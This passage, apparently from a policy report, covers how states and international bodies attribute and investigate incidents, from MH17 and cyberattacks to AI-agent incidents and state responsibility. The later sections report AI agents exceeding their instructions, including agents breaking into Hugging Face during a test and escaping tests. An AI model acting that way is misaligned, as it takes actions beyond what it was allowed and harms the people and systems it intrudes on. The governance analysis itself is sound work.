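Russia took the ICAO decision more seriously, at least in form, and appealed on 18 September to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Associated Press' *Russia appeals global aviation agency’s decision blaming it for downing MH17* (2025) reported that Russia challenged the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction, the facts and the procedure. Russia's foreign ministry called the Netherlands "an interested party" and accused Ukraine of fabricating evidence, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority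 ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025).

Russia could have ignored this ruling as well, so its appeal suggests that it saw some disadvantage in leaving the decision unchallenged. The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025) reported that Australia and the Netherlands want Russia to accept responsibility and pay damages. The families already had a detailed public judgment from the Dutch court, which also awarded them more than €16 million from the three convicted men. But the men remained beyond the court's reach, and the findings did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

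### Would it have helped to include the accused?

Russia took part in some of the investigations into MH17. Its experts joined the safety inquiry and commented on the draft report, and the Dutch board published the comments it rejected, along with its reasons. Russia was also a full party to the ICAO case until it withdrew in June 2024. After losing, it accused ICAO of ignoring its arguments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17 downing, challenging ICAO findings* (2025). Russia did not accept the findings in either case, but taking part put its technical objections on record, where other specialists could judge the replies.

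Pulatov's acquittal is a better reason to take part. His lawyers challenged the evidence in open court, and the judges rejected the prosecution's case against him while convicting the other defendants. That makes the convictions somewhat more believable to an outsider, which would have been hard to achieve if nobody had spoken for the defence.

The Syrian case shows the danger of letting the accused's side control whether an inquiry survives. Russia's vote helped make the mechanism legitimate in 2015, but its veto let it end the mechanism when it disliked the results. The OPCW's later team had less support from Russia and Syria and worse access to the country, yet it could finish its work. Investigators may have to choose between the cooperation of the accused's side and an inquiry that side can't shut down, at least when the accused has an ally with a Security Council veto.

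In the *Cheonan* case, South Korea had good reason to keep North Korean officers away from its intelligence, but it could still have offered them a limited inspection. For example, it could have given samples of the residue to laboratories in two countries that both sides accepted, let North Korean scientists watch the tests, and asked for the submarines' logs in return. North Korea would probably have refused or rejected the results. But the offer would also have been for China, Russia and the many South Koreans who doubted their own government, all of whom had less reason than North Korea to reject an inconvenient answer.

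The same limited access could work in the invented port case. B's specialists could watch C copy the crane system's logs and take away an identical copy, without joining the team that writes the report. B could then no longer claim that C had altered the logs after that day, though it could still claim that C had altered them earlier. C would therefore need to invite B quickly, before C had worked out what the logs contained.

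## Could an international body attribute cyberattacks?

An international body could probably attribute some cyberattacks, but governments have never created one. Cyberattacks are the closest comparison to AI incidents because the evidence is mostly digital, private companies hold much of it, and an accused government can plausibly deny responsibility. Between 2014 and 2017, the Atlantic Council, Microsoft and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each published a design for such a body, but governments still accuse each other through national and joint statements. UN members have agreed that accusations should be substantiated but have not agreed on how.

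### How governments accuse each other now

A public accusation usually starts with a national assessment. Intelligence agencies compare the forensic traces with secret intelligence and tell ministers how confident they are. Ministers can then say nothing, complain privately or go public. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft policy paper, gives several reasons for silence. A government may want to keep watching the intruder, hide how it detected the attack, or protect negotiations on another subject. A company may also stay silent because the attacking state is a customer.

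A government that decides to make a public accusation often shares part of its assessment with allies and asks them to support it. Some allies repeat the accusation, while others only express concern. Indictments or sanctions may come before or after the joint statement.

In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it said was directly involved with Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telecommunications companies. On 27 August, agencies from the United States and twelve other countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, published a joint advisory. The agencies named Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies as suppliers to China's military and intelligence services. They also listed software flaws and internet addresses that the intruders had used, so that other companies could look for them. But they did not publish the evidence that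 tied the three companies to the Chinese state, and China denies the accusation.

Thirteen countries signed, but they may not all have investigated. The Dutch intelligence services said they could confirm part of the American findings from their own intelligence. That is more informative to an outsider than a signature because it shows which part of the case has a second source.

On 19 October China's Ministry of State Security made its own accusation, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand of phone that the centre's staff used. It then entered the centre's computers with stolen passwords, and from August 2023 it used 42 hacking tools there. China's computer emergency centre published a technical report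 that compared one of the tools to DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that leaked in 2017. Anyone could have studied the toolkit since then, so the resemblance is at most weak evidence that the NSA was responsible.

Both accusers published enough detail for defenders to check their own networks, but outsiders could not use it to confirm who was responsible. There is no public sign that either government offered the other its original records, or that an outside body compared the two cases. EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, has questioned the value of repeating such accusations at the UN when "everyone has already been named and no one seems to be ashamed".

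Companies and the press accuse states more often than governments do. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Only private organisations, including news media, publicly attributed the attack in 48 cases, and only governments did in 15. Both made public attributions in seven cases, and nobody did in the other 12. The incidents came from a list of state-sponsored operations, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks in general go unattributed.

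Grindal and colleagues also doubt that American indictments will persuade other countries. A grand jury hears the case in secret, and the accused cannot present evidence to it. An indictment can still give the public far more information than a diplomatic statement, as happened after the attack on Sony Pictures.

### North Korea's offer over the Sony hack

In November 2014 hackers disrupted Sony Pictures' business and published its emails, employees' personal information and unreleased films. They threatened to attack cinemas if the company released *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea.

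*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), lists the FBI's three published reasons for attributing the Sony attack to North Korea. The software that deleted Sony's data was linked to earlier North Korean programs, the attackers had used some of the same internet infrastructure as in previous operations, and their tools resembled those used in an attack on South Korean banks. The FBI said it could not reveal more without exposing its sources and methods, and some security specialists remained unconvinced.

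North Korea's foreign ministry proposed a joint investigation the next day and said it could prove that the country was not involved. It also threatened "serious consequences" if Washington refused. A White House spokesman replied that if North Korea wanted to help, it could admit its guilt and compensate Sony. President Obama imposed new sanctions on 2 January.

North Korea's offer was weak because it did not say which records or officials it would make available. But the United States had a reason to refuse even a better offer. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, and that this had helped convince American officials that North Korea was responsible. Showing this evidence to North Korean investigators would probably have cut off the NSA's access.

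More evidence came out without a joint inquiry. In February 2016 a group of security companies led by Novetta published a technical report that connected the attack to a hacking group called Lazarus but did not blame a government. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and published a long account of the email and social media accounts behind the attack. An independent body could perhaps have done the Novetta group's work sooner. It would have struggled to go further, because much of the evidence against Park came from accounts that American investigators had searched under court warrants.

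### Three designs for an attribution body

*Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a 2014 report by Healey, Mallery and colleagues for the Atlantic Council, contains the earliest of the three designs. The report grew out of a NATO workshop in Stockholm. The table compares its proposed council with the Microsoft and RAND designs.

| | Atlantic Council, 2014 | Microsoft, 2016 | RAND, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
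| Members | Governments would take part | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | 20 to 40 experts, none representing a government |
| Evidence | Probably what governments and companies chose to provide | Technical evidence from governments and companies | The victim's records, plus material that others volunteer |
| Test for a finding | Consensus | Peer review | A stated level of confidence, with any dissent published |
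| Main obstacle | States would have to agree to be judged | Governments' reluctance to give up control | Money, and no intelligence of its own |

According to Davis and colleagues, the Atlantic Council's proposed body would have reached a consensus on which states had run illegal cyber campaigns and settled the disputes that followed. It might also have helped to enforce its decisions. This would have required a lot from governments, although most of the report was about finding measures that needed little legal or political action by states. Outsiders would also learn from a consensus how many members agreed, but not how strong the evidence was. If the accused state or a close ally had a seat, it could block a finding, much as Russia's veto ended the chemical weapons inquiry in Syria.

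Microsoft modelled its proposed body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Charney and colleagues wanted experts from at least the five permanent members of the Security Council, so American, Chinese and Russian specialists would have worked together. The body would take only serious cases at first, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or thefts of trade secrets, and would publish some of its findings. Charney and colleagues noted that criminal courts also face suspects who deny everything and ringleaders who use proxies. Courts deal with this by deciding who must prove the case and how much proof is enough. Microsoft's paper did not suggest an answer to either question for cyberattacks.

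The comparison with the IAEA is also a little misleading. Nuclear inspectors get their powers from agreements with governments and can visit known sites. A cyberattack could come from a rented server in a country with no part in the dispute, and no treaty like the IAEA's covers computer networks.

RAND's study, which Microsoft paid for, excludes governments from its proposed attribution body for three reasons. States often rely on evidence they won't publish, they make accusations for political purposes, and they would try to keep investigators away from their own operations. Davis, one of the researchers, says in CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* that the politics of including them would be too difficult.

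RAND's consortium would work a little like the US Supreme Court. The victim of an attack would ask it to investigate, and a minority of members could vote to take the case. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would study the technical evidence. Its members would analyse the evidence separately, partly so that companies did not have to reveal their methods to competitors, and then try to agree. The rest of the consortium would check their work for mistakes. Before publication, the people and governments concerned could respond to the findings or send more evidence. The consortium would not recommend any punishment.

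That chance to respond is the closest any of these designs comes to joint review. An accused government could point out a mistake without recognising the consortium as a court. But it would see the findings only after the investigators had formed a view, and it could not demand the victim's original records.

*Stateless Attribution* left the budget open. *Cyberattack Attribution*, published the same year by a University of Washington team (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017), estimated that a similar body would cost $40 million in its first year and $30 million a year after that. Companies would pay for it. A committee of experts would investigate, but the member companies would have to approve each accusation by a supermajority, which would give them a chance to protect an important customer. It would be safer to let the companies control the budget and leave the findings to the experts.

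### Why nobody built them

As far as the public record shows, none of these plans reached negotiation, so governments never formally rejected them. In April 2017 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, emphasised that states could make their own decisions about attribution. Microsoft's *Growing consensus on the need for an international treaty* noted this but still called for a body that included governments. Microsoft's later paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, instead proposed a non-governmental body whose reports governments could not veto.

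But politics would still have affected a consortium without governments. Davis and colleagues suggested Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as possible members alongside Microsoft and CrowdStrike. A few months later the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software, and in 2019 it restricted American exports to Huawei. An American company would have found it hard to share evidence of a serious attack with firms that its own government considered a security risk. If the Russian and Chinese companies had stayed away, the consortium would have looked like another Western coalition.

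Davis and colleagues also worried that if rich companies funded the body, they would appear to be buying influence, and suggested that charities could fund the first few years. Microsoft helped fund the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019. It has mostly helped victims and documented the harm attacks cause, and has not taken on the role of judging states that Microsoft had proposed.

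Davis and colleagues accepted that the consortium, without access to intelligence, would sometimes have to announce that it could not reach a finding without government help. It could have reached other findings from technical evidence alone. In 2013, for example, the American company Mandiant traced thefts from at least 141 organisations to a group it called APT1, and suggested that the group was a unit of the Chinese military. Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical indicators and described the buildings where it believed the hackers worked.

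China called Mandiant's accusation groundless, and at least one Western specialist said the company had not properly ruled out other suspects. An international consortium would have faced the same denial, but it would have had to answer the specialist's objection before publishing.

### Should accusers have to publish evidence?

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr argues that international law should require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to check or corroborate the claim. The evidence would have to be detailed enough for a security company, a university or another government to look for supporting or contradictory facts of its own. It would not have to meet the standard of a criminal court, and a government could still complain privately without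 publishing anything.

Eichensehr expects such a rule to expose mistakes and make true accusations easier to believe. It would also help lawyers see what states do online, which they need to know to say what customary law allows. She would keep the current mix of governments, companies and researchers even if an international body existed, because independent investigators can correct each other.

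Intelligence agencies have good reason to object to publishing evidence, since they can lose a source by doing so. Mandiant admitted that publishing its indicators would shorten their useful life, because attackers would change their methods. A careful attacker might leave only the kind of evidence that the victim could not publish, and a rule requiring publication would then prevent the victim from making an accusation. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that states had no legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution. The United States and France have taken similar positions.

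These objections are stronger against a high standard of proof than against Eichensehr's. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, argues that attribution must be "beyond reasonable doubt" if rules are to work. Few governments could meet that standard in public, especially when showing who gave the order. Under Eichensehr's rule, the United States could probably have accused North Korea of the Sony hack, but it would have had to publish the supporting details in December 2014 instead of letting them emerge over four years. Some accusers would still have to choose between staying silent and losing a source. There is also no obvious way to enforce the rule, since the main penalty for publishing too little would be disbelief, as it is now.

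### What UN members have agreed

In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote that accusations that states had committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They added that an attack appearing to come from a country might not be enough to blame that country's government. The experts did not say how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it, so Americans can argue that a confidential briefing for allies is enough, and Chinese officials can demand publication. Also in 2015, China called speculation that it was involved in a hack of the US government's personnel office neither "responsible nor scientific".

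A second group, from 25 countries, gave more detailed advice in 2021. It told states to consider the technical evidence, the scale of the incident, its wider context and the results of consultations between the states concerned. It also advised an affected state to notify the state from which the activity seems to come. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting that the information in it is correct. In the port case, B could therefore confirm that it had received C's logs without admitting anything about the broker.

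All UN members endorsed the 2015 cyber norms in 2021. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the norms politically binding but argues that agreement alone has not been enough. Members can accuse each other of breaking the norms, but the norms did not create a body to investigate those accusations.

The UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026 but does not attribute cyberattacks. Its members discuss norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences. Lawfare, an American publication on security law, argues that consensus at the UN now tends to combine opposing views in language that is hard to put into practice. If members tried to use the forum to judge a particular attack, the accused state could refuse its consent.

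Specialists from rival countries can still work together on the rules for attributing cyberattacks, which are much easier to agree on when nobody has to say who carried out a particular attack. In December 2025 a Chinese and European group published *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025). One of the institutions behind it was the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely reported to be affiliated with the ministry that had accused the NSA two months earlier.

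### How AI agents change the problem

Agents make parts of these designs outdated. Davis and colleagues wanted a permanent body partly because investigators learn by comparing many attacks from the same group over several years. Such comparisons work less well if agents write new code for every operation, or if criminals and spies share a tool such as Artex. RAND's design also let the consortium choose a limited number of cases. But if one operator can use agents to attack hundreds of organisations, the investigators would first have to decide which intrusions belong together.

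AI agents also add a step to the investigation. Herbert Lin, an American cyber policy researcher whose work Grindal and colleagues describe, separates three findings: which machine carried out the attack, which person operated it, and who was ultimately responsible. Investigators must also compare an agent's instructions with its actions, since its operator may not have asked for a break-in. A report that named the right operator but skipped this comparison could accuse them of an attack when the break-in was an accident.

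In other cases, AI agents make an attribution body without government members more practical. RAND expected most of the evidence to be on the victim's computers, with intelligence agencies filling the gaps. An AI developer's records can now fill some of those gaps, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack, unless the attacker ran an open-weight model privately.

The consortium would therefore need the big AI developers to cooperate, and probably to join. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 shows that this would be awkward, because the same company supplied the model, held the records and accused a state. Another developer might itself be a suspect. RAND's proposal would have let members withdraw from a case when they wished, but a developer whose model was involved should have to withdraw from judging the case and still hand over its records.

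## Which existing bodies could investigate an AI incident?

Several existing bodies could investigate an AI incident, but few have both a broad remit and strong powers. An inquiry under the Hague Convention or a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could cover almost any incident, but only if the accused state has agreed to it. Chemical weapons inspectors can enter a country within days, but only to look for chemical weapons. Governments created all of these mechanisms to deal with other dangers.

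| Mechanism | Who can start it | Must the accused consent? | What it may see | Does it assign blame? | How fast it works | Which AI incidents it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention inquiry | The disputing states together | Yes | What the states choose to provide | Only if they ask it to | Months | Any dispute between states about facts |
| Security Council, Article 34 | Nine of 15 members, without a veto | No, but it may need consent to enter the country | What states provide, or more under a binding order | It can | Days to approve, months to report | Any that could endanger peace |
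| UN Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, often at a state's request | Yes, for visits | Open sources and what states provide | Rarely | Weeks to months once inside | Potentially any that threaten peace |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | A state that accepts its authority, or the parties together | Yes, sometimes in advance | Evidence from the parties and its own inquiries | It can find a violation, usually in private | Over four months in its first case | Serious violations of the laws of war |
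| Annex 13 (aviation) | The state where the accident happened | No, but the accused may run the inquiry | Wreckage, flight recorders and documents | No | First report in 30 days, final report ideally in a year | Accidents and near-accidents of civil aircraft |
| OPCW | Any member state | Members consent when they join | Suspect sites, with limits to protect secrets | In some cases, since 2018 | Inside a site in about five days | Those involving chemical weapons |
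| IAEA | The agency itself | Mostly in advance, by treaty | Nuclear material, sites and records | It can report a broken agreement | Hours for some visits, months for disputed ones | Those involving nuclear material |
| ICJ | A state | Yes, sometimes in advance | The parties' evidence and reports by its own experts | Yes | Usually years | Legal disputes that both states have let it decide |

### Inquiry under the Hague Convention

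B and C could set up an international commission of inquiry into the crane collision, as Britain and Russia did after the Dogger Bank shooting. The procedure dates from 1899, and governments expanded its rules in the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, adopted at The Hague on 18 October 1907. *International Commissions Of Inquiry*, a reprint of the 1899 text, says that the disputing states make a special agreement setting out the facts in question and the commissioners' powers, and that the commissioners hear both sides.

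This procedure would suit an AI incident because it is not limited to particular subjects. B and C could appoint software engineers instead of admirals and give them a single question about the port's logs. But the 1907 rules only recommend an inquiry, and only for disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests". They also require each state to provide information "as fully as they may think possible", so B would decide how much of its evidence to hand over. Each government can decide what to do with the findings, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

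The rules are more helpful for obtaining the company's records in A. Commissioners can ask a third country that has joined the convention to help them collect evidence on its territory. That country can refuse only if it thinks the request would harm its sovereignty or safety. A could easily use this exception if the company also worked for its armed forces, but it would have to give a reason.

### The Security Council and the Secretary-General

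Under Article 34 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause one, to decide whether it is likely to endanger peace. C therefore wouldn't have to prove that an AI agent moved the cranes before asking for an investigation. The investigation would need nine votes, though, and any permanent member could veto it.

The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but members have mostly ignored this rule. In 1959 the Soviet Union voted against sending a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos, but the Council's president ruled that creating a subcommittee was a procedural matter, which no member could veto. The subcommittee could collect statements and documents but couldn't force anyone to provide them. To compel evidence, the Council would need to issue a binding order under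 Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace, and any permanent member could veto it.

The Secretary-General can investigate without a vote. Article 99 lets him bring any threat to peace to the Council's attention, which implies that he can look into whether one exists. He still needs a government's permission to send a team into its territory, as the General Assembly confirmed in a 1991 declaration.

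Even when both sides ask for an investigation, investigators may not get the access they need. In July 2022 an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners of war at Olenivka, a prison camp run by Russian-backed forces. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other, and both asked the UN to investigate. The Secretary-General appointed a team in August but disbanded it the following January because it had no guarantee of safe access to the site. Investigators of an AI incident could face a similar problem if both governments publicly welcomed them but a ministry or company refused to let them copy data from its servers.

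The UN Secretary-General keeps a list of experts and laboratories for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, and any UN member can ask him to investigate. Syria did so in March 2013. The team he sent reached Damascus in August, after months of argument over which sites it could visit. Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The team was already nearby and confirmed the use of sarin in less than four weeks, although determining who was responsible was outside its mandate. A similar list of AI specialists would save the time it takes to recruit a team, but it would not shorten negotiations over access, which caused most of the delay in Syria.

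### The 2017 mission in eastern Ukraine

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission is a group of 15 experts who can investigate serious violations of the laws of war. More than 70 states have accepted its authority in advance, and any of them can ask it to investigate another. In all other cases, it needs the consent of the states involved. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital at Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015, the commission offered its services but did not get that consent. An article on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross described the commission as dormant.

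The commission's first investigation came in 2017, more than 25 years after it was founded. It concerned an explosion that hit an armoured vehicle on 23 April near Pryshyb, in a part of eastern Ukraine outside government control. The vehicle belonged to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include both Russia and Ukraine. The explosion killed a paramedic and injured two other people.

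Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, asked its secretary general to send independent experts and suggested using the commission, according to *Support of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC)*, from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The OSCE and the commission then signed a memorandum and a separate arrangement for the case. No state had to accuse another or accept the commission's authority over its own conduct.

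The team's task was also narrow. The OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* describes a forensic study of the blast and a technical assessment. On 7 September the OSCE (2017) announced the team's conclusion that nobody had targeted the patrol. The team attributed the blast to an anti-vehicle mine and found that laying it on a road civilians used had broken the laws of war, but did not identify who had laid the mine.

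If an AI agent damaged an international organisation's systems, the organisation could copy this approach and give investigators its logs without waiting for any government to admit involvement. But the commission's mandate covers armed conflict, so it would have little basis for investigating a peacetime attack on C's port. The success in Ukraine also did not make Russia more willing to accept such investigations, and in 2019 Russia withdrew its advance acceptance of the commission's authority.

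### Why aviation separates safety from blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, the country where a civil aircraft crashes leads the safety investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative. These representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and help read the flight recorders. They can't publish what they learn without the lead country's permission.

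The investigators send a preliminary report to the other countries within 30 days. They should finish within a year if possible, and otherwise publish an update on each anniversary of the accident. The other countries have 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report before the investigators publish it. The investigators must either change the report in response to a country's comments or, if that country wants, attach them.

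The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Police and courts deal with blame separately, and can make only limited use of cockpit recordings and witness statements. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit mistakes if they don't expect their words to be used in a prosecution. The separation also makes it easier for a government to take part while denying responsibility.

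These rules would fit the port case well. C would lead the investigation because the cranes collided there. B would take part as the operator's country, and A as the country where the company developed the agent. All three would have access to the evidence. But Annex 13 would currently apply only if the agent had contributed to an accident or serious near miss involving a civil aircraft, for example by sending a false instruction to a cockpit.

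The country leading an investigation may also be the main suspect. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the safety investigation because the crash had happened on its territory. Its 2021 report blamed an error by an air defence unit, but Canada's safety board complained that the report did not adequately explain why the missiles had been fired. A lead country can hand the investigation to another state, as Ukraine did after MH17. Similar rules for AI incidents could require the lead country to do this whenever another participant accuses it.

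Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into this system. Investigators who suspect sabotage must tell the security authorities, and the case becomes partly criminal. After an AI incident, they might not know for months whether it was an accident. Staff at the company in A could speak openly about a malfunction and later become witnesses or suspects in an espionage case.

### Chemical and nuclear inspectors

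Each member of the OPCW has the unusually strong right to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. Inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country.

No member has ever used this right. Governments may worry about looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, or about facing an inspection in return. The accused state can also use the 108 hours to move equipment, and deleting an AI system's logs would take far less time.

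If someone used a chatbot to help make a nerve agent, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could identify the poison and inspect the laboratory. It would have no clear right to the chatbot developer's transcripts, although the developer's government could offer them.

The IAEA has similar limits. If an AI agent interfered with the controls of a nuclear plant, IAEA inspectors could check whether any nuclear material was missing, and the agency could send safety experts if the host country asked. Finding out who had instructed the AI agent would be outside the IAEA's usual work.

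The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if its normal access isn't enough. In 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council but did not get into the sites. Even a strong right of inspection depends on what other governments will do if a state refuses.

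### The *Corfu Channel* case

The International Court of Justice can decide whether a state broke international law, but only when both states in the dispute have accepted its authority. They can agree to bring a particular case, sign a treaty that refers disputes to the court, or accept its authority over legal disputes in general. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that currently accepts the court's authority in general, and it does so with exceptions.

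The International Court of Justice can appoint experts and ask for documents. If a state refuses, the judges can record the refusal but cannot search its archives. In a case that ended in 2007, Bosnia wanted uncensored minutes from a Serbian defence council, and the court declined to order Serbia to produce them. A government accused over an AI incident could try to withhold the instructions given to an AI agent in the same way.

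In *Corfu Channel*, its first contested case, the court reached a judgment without knowing who had carried out the attack. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and took mines as evidence. The court used this evidence but also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by collecting it. If C broke into the company's servers in A to copy the session records, the court might likewise use the records but rule that C had violated A's sovereignty.

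In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines that struck British warships in Albanian waters. It sent Norwegian, Swedish and Dutch naval experts to the coast, and they concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. In April 1949, almost two years after Britain brought the case, the court held Albania responsible because the Albanian government must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The duty of due diligence rests largely on this ruling, which covered only what a state knowingly allows on its territory.

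The court also considered how a victim could prove what another government knew. A government's control of territory does not prove that it knew what happened there, but it makes evidence harder for outsiders to collect. Britain could therefore rely more heavily on indirect evidence, if that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. C could use the same argument about servers in A. For example, if the company had twice warned A's cybersecurity agency about the broker, A could hardly claim ignorance.

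### When a state is responsible for an AI agent

To help settle legal responsibility for the crane collision under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, an inquiry would have to distinguish four situations:

- **B's navy runs the agent.** B is responsible even if the agent ignored its orders. Under Article 7, a state can't escape responsibility because one of its own bodies exceeded its authority.
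- **B has legally authorised a company to carry out government cyber operations.** B is also responsible if the company's agent goes too far during such an operation.
- **B gives a private broker lawful instructions.** B does not usually take on the risk that he will carry them out unlawfully. But if B effectively controlled the operation, it may be responsible even if he ignored a particular order.
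- **No government was involved.** Neither A nor B is responsible for the collision itself, but either may have failed in its duty to prevent harm from its territory.

The last situation is probably the most common when a private company's agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign ministry instead of Hugging Face in July 2026. The United States would probably not have been responsible for the break-in unless American officials had directed or controlled the test. OpenAI could have faced claims under national law, but, as the Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* notes, international law does not directly bind companies.

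The duty to prevent harm would have been difficult to apply in time. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only about a week after it ended. If the duty begins when a government learns about a particular attack, the United States could have done little to stop this one. The ministry's government would have to argue that American officials should have known such tests were dangerous and should have required better safeguards beforehand. Each public report of agents escaping from a test will make that argument easier to make.

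Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* supports this broader reading. It says that states arguably must try to prevent or reduce harm from agents developed or used on their territory, including harm from malfunctions. Some lawyers have questioned whether rules on cross-border harm apply when the damage is purely digital, because the main UN text on preventing such harm refers to "physical consequences". *Treaty-Following AI* responds by citing Talita Dias, who found that most states that have taken a position think the duty applies online too. The crane collision would count under either view, but a theft of the port's customer records might not count under the narrower one.

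National law may also limit what A can do about the company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses whether US computer intrusion law could apply to a company whose agent broke into a system without direct human instruction. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an agent very differently. If A's law has this gap, A could find it hard to punish the company even if it wanted to, and C could argue that leaving the gap open was a failure of care.

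### Where legal scholars disagree

Scholars disagree about whether an agent's independence weakens its government's responsibility. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent. They are concerned with automated defences, which can block or reroute traffic before anyone has considered the effects abroad. C's defences might, for example, cut off a server in B that a hospital was using. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes Jaemin Lee's argument that AI systems may eventually move so far beyond human control that it would be problematic to hold owners responsible for conduct they knew nothing about. The article rejects this and argues that existing rules can cover both current and future systems.

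The second position is stronger when a government runs the system. Under the 2001 Articles, whether conduct is attributed to a state does not generally depend on what anyone intended. If it did, governments could avoid responsibility by giving their agents more freedom. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* concludes that autonomy makes it harder to hold individuals responsible, but that is a separate question from whether the state is responsible.

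Just Security appears to take the opposite view when it says that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state". This fits most private agents but is too broad for military ones. The wording of the rules still leaves some doubt, because the UN commission that wrote them assumed that people would be involved in a state's acts. *Treaty-Following AI* cites Samuli Haataja's point that the rules also refer to "entities", which could include software. Lawyers may not need to settle this, because they could instead attribute the officer's decision to use the agent to the state. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers a state's responsibility for earlier failures, when it was developing or buying the system.

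A state is responsible for conduct attributed to it only if that conduct also broke an obligation. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, argues that states should answer for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the AI systems they use, even unintended ones. He thinks a government that skipped adequate testing couldn't blame an attacker who used a well-known method of manipulating AI, and that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might excuse it. Just Security is less confident that a foreseeability standard would help victims, because AI agents may act in ways nobody could have foreseen.

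Marques's test would make some reviews easier, because investigators could examine test results and safety warnings instead of trying to reconstruct what B's officials were thinking. But it would not answer every question, since some legal rules depend on knowledge or purpose. Governments would also argue about how specific a prediction must be. For example, B's navy could probably foresee that an agent might enter the wrong computer without foreseeing that two cranes would collide.

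The evidence needed for any of these tests may stay secret. Malik and colleagues point out that a government could keep full records of who authorised an operation and never show them to its parliament or the public. Legal experts are trying to clarify the rules in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which is still in preparation. Contributors met in April 2026 to discuss state responsibility for AI-enabled operations.

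States could avoid much of the argument by agreeing to pay for damage without proof of fault, as they have for objects launched into space. *Treaty-Following AI* says this is possible but that a new treaty would probably take a long time. Under the space rules, a launching state pays for damage on the ground even if a private company owned the object. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. A similar rule for AI could require A to compensate C without a finding about what A's officials knew. But C would still have to show that the agent came from A, and a copy of an open-weight model is much harder to trace than a satellite.

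## Can evidence be checked without revealing secrets?

Investigators can check some evidence without seeing the secrets stored beside it. Arms inspectors have worked under such limits for decades, and a company can already prove that a log entry is unaltered without showing anyone the rest of the log. But many of the tools that researchers propose for AI don't exist yet, and most are designed to check how countries train and use large models rather than to reconstruct a single incident.

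### Proof that a government can't show

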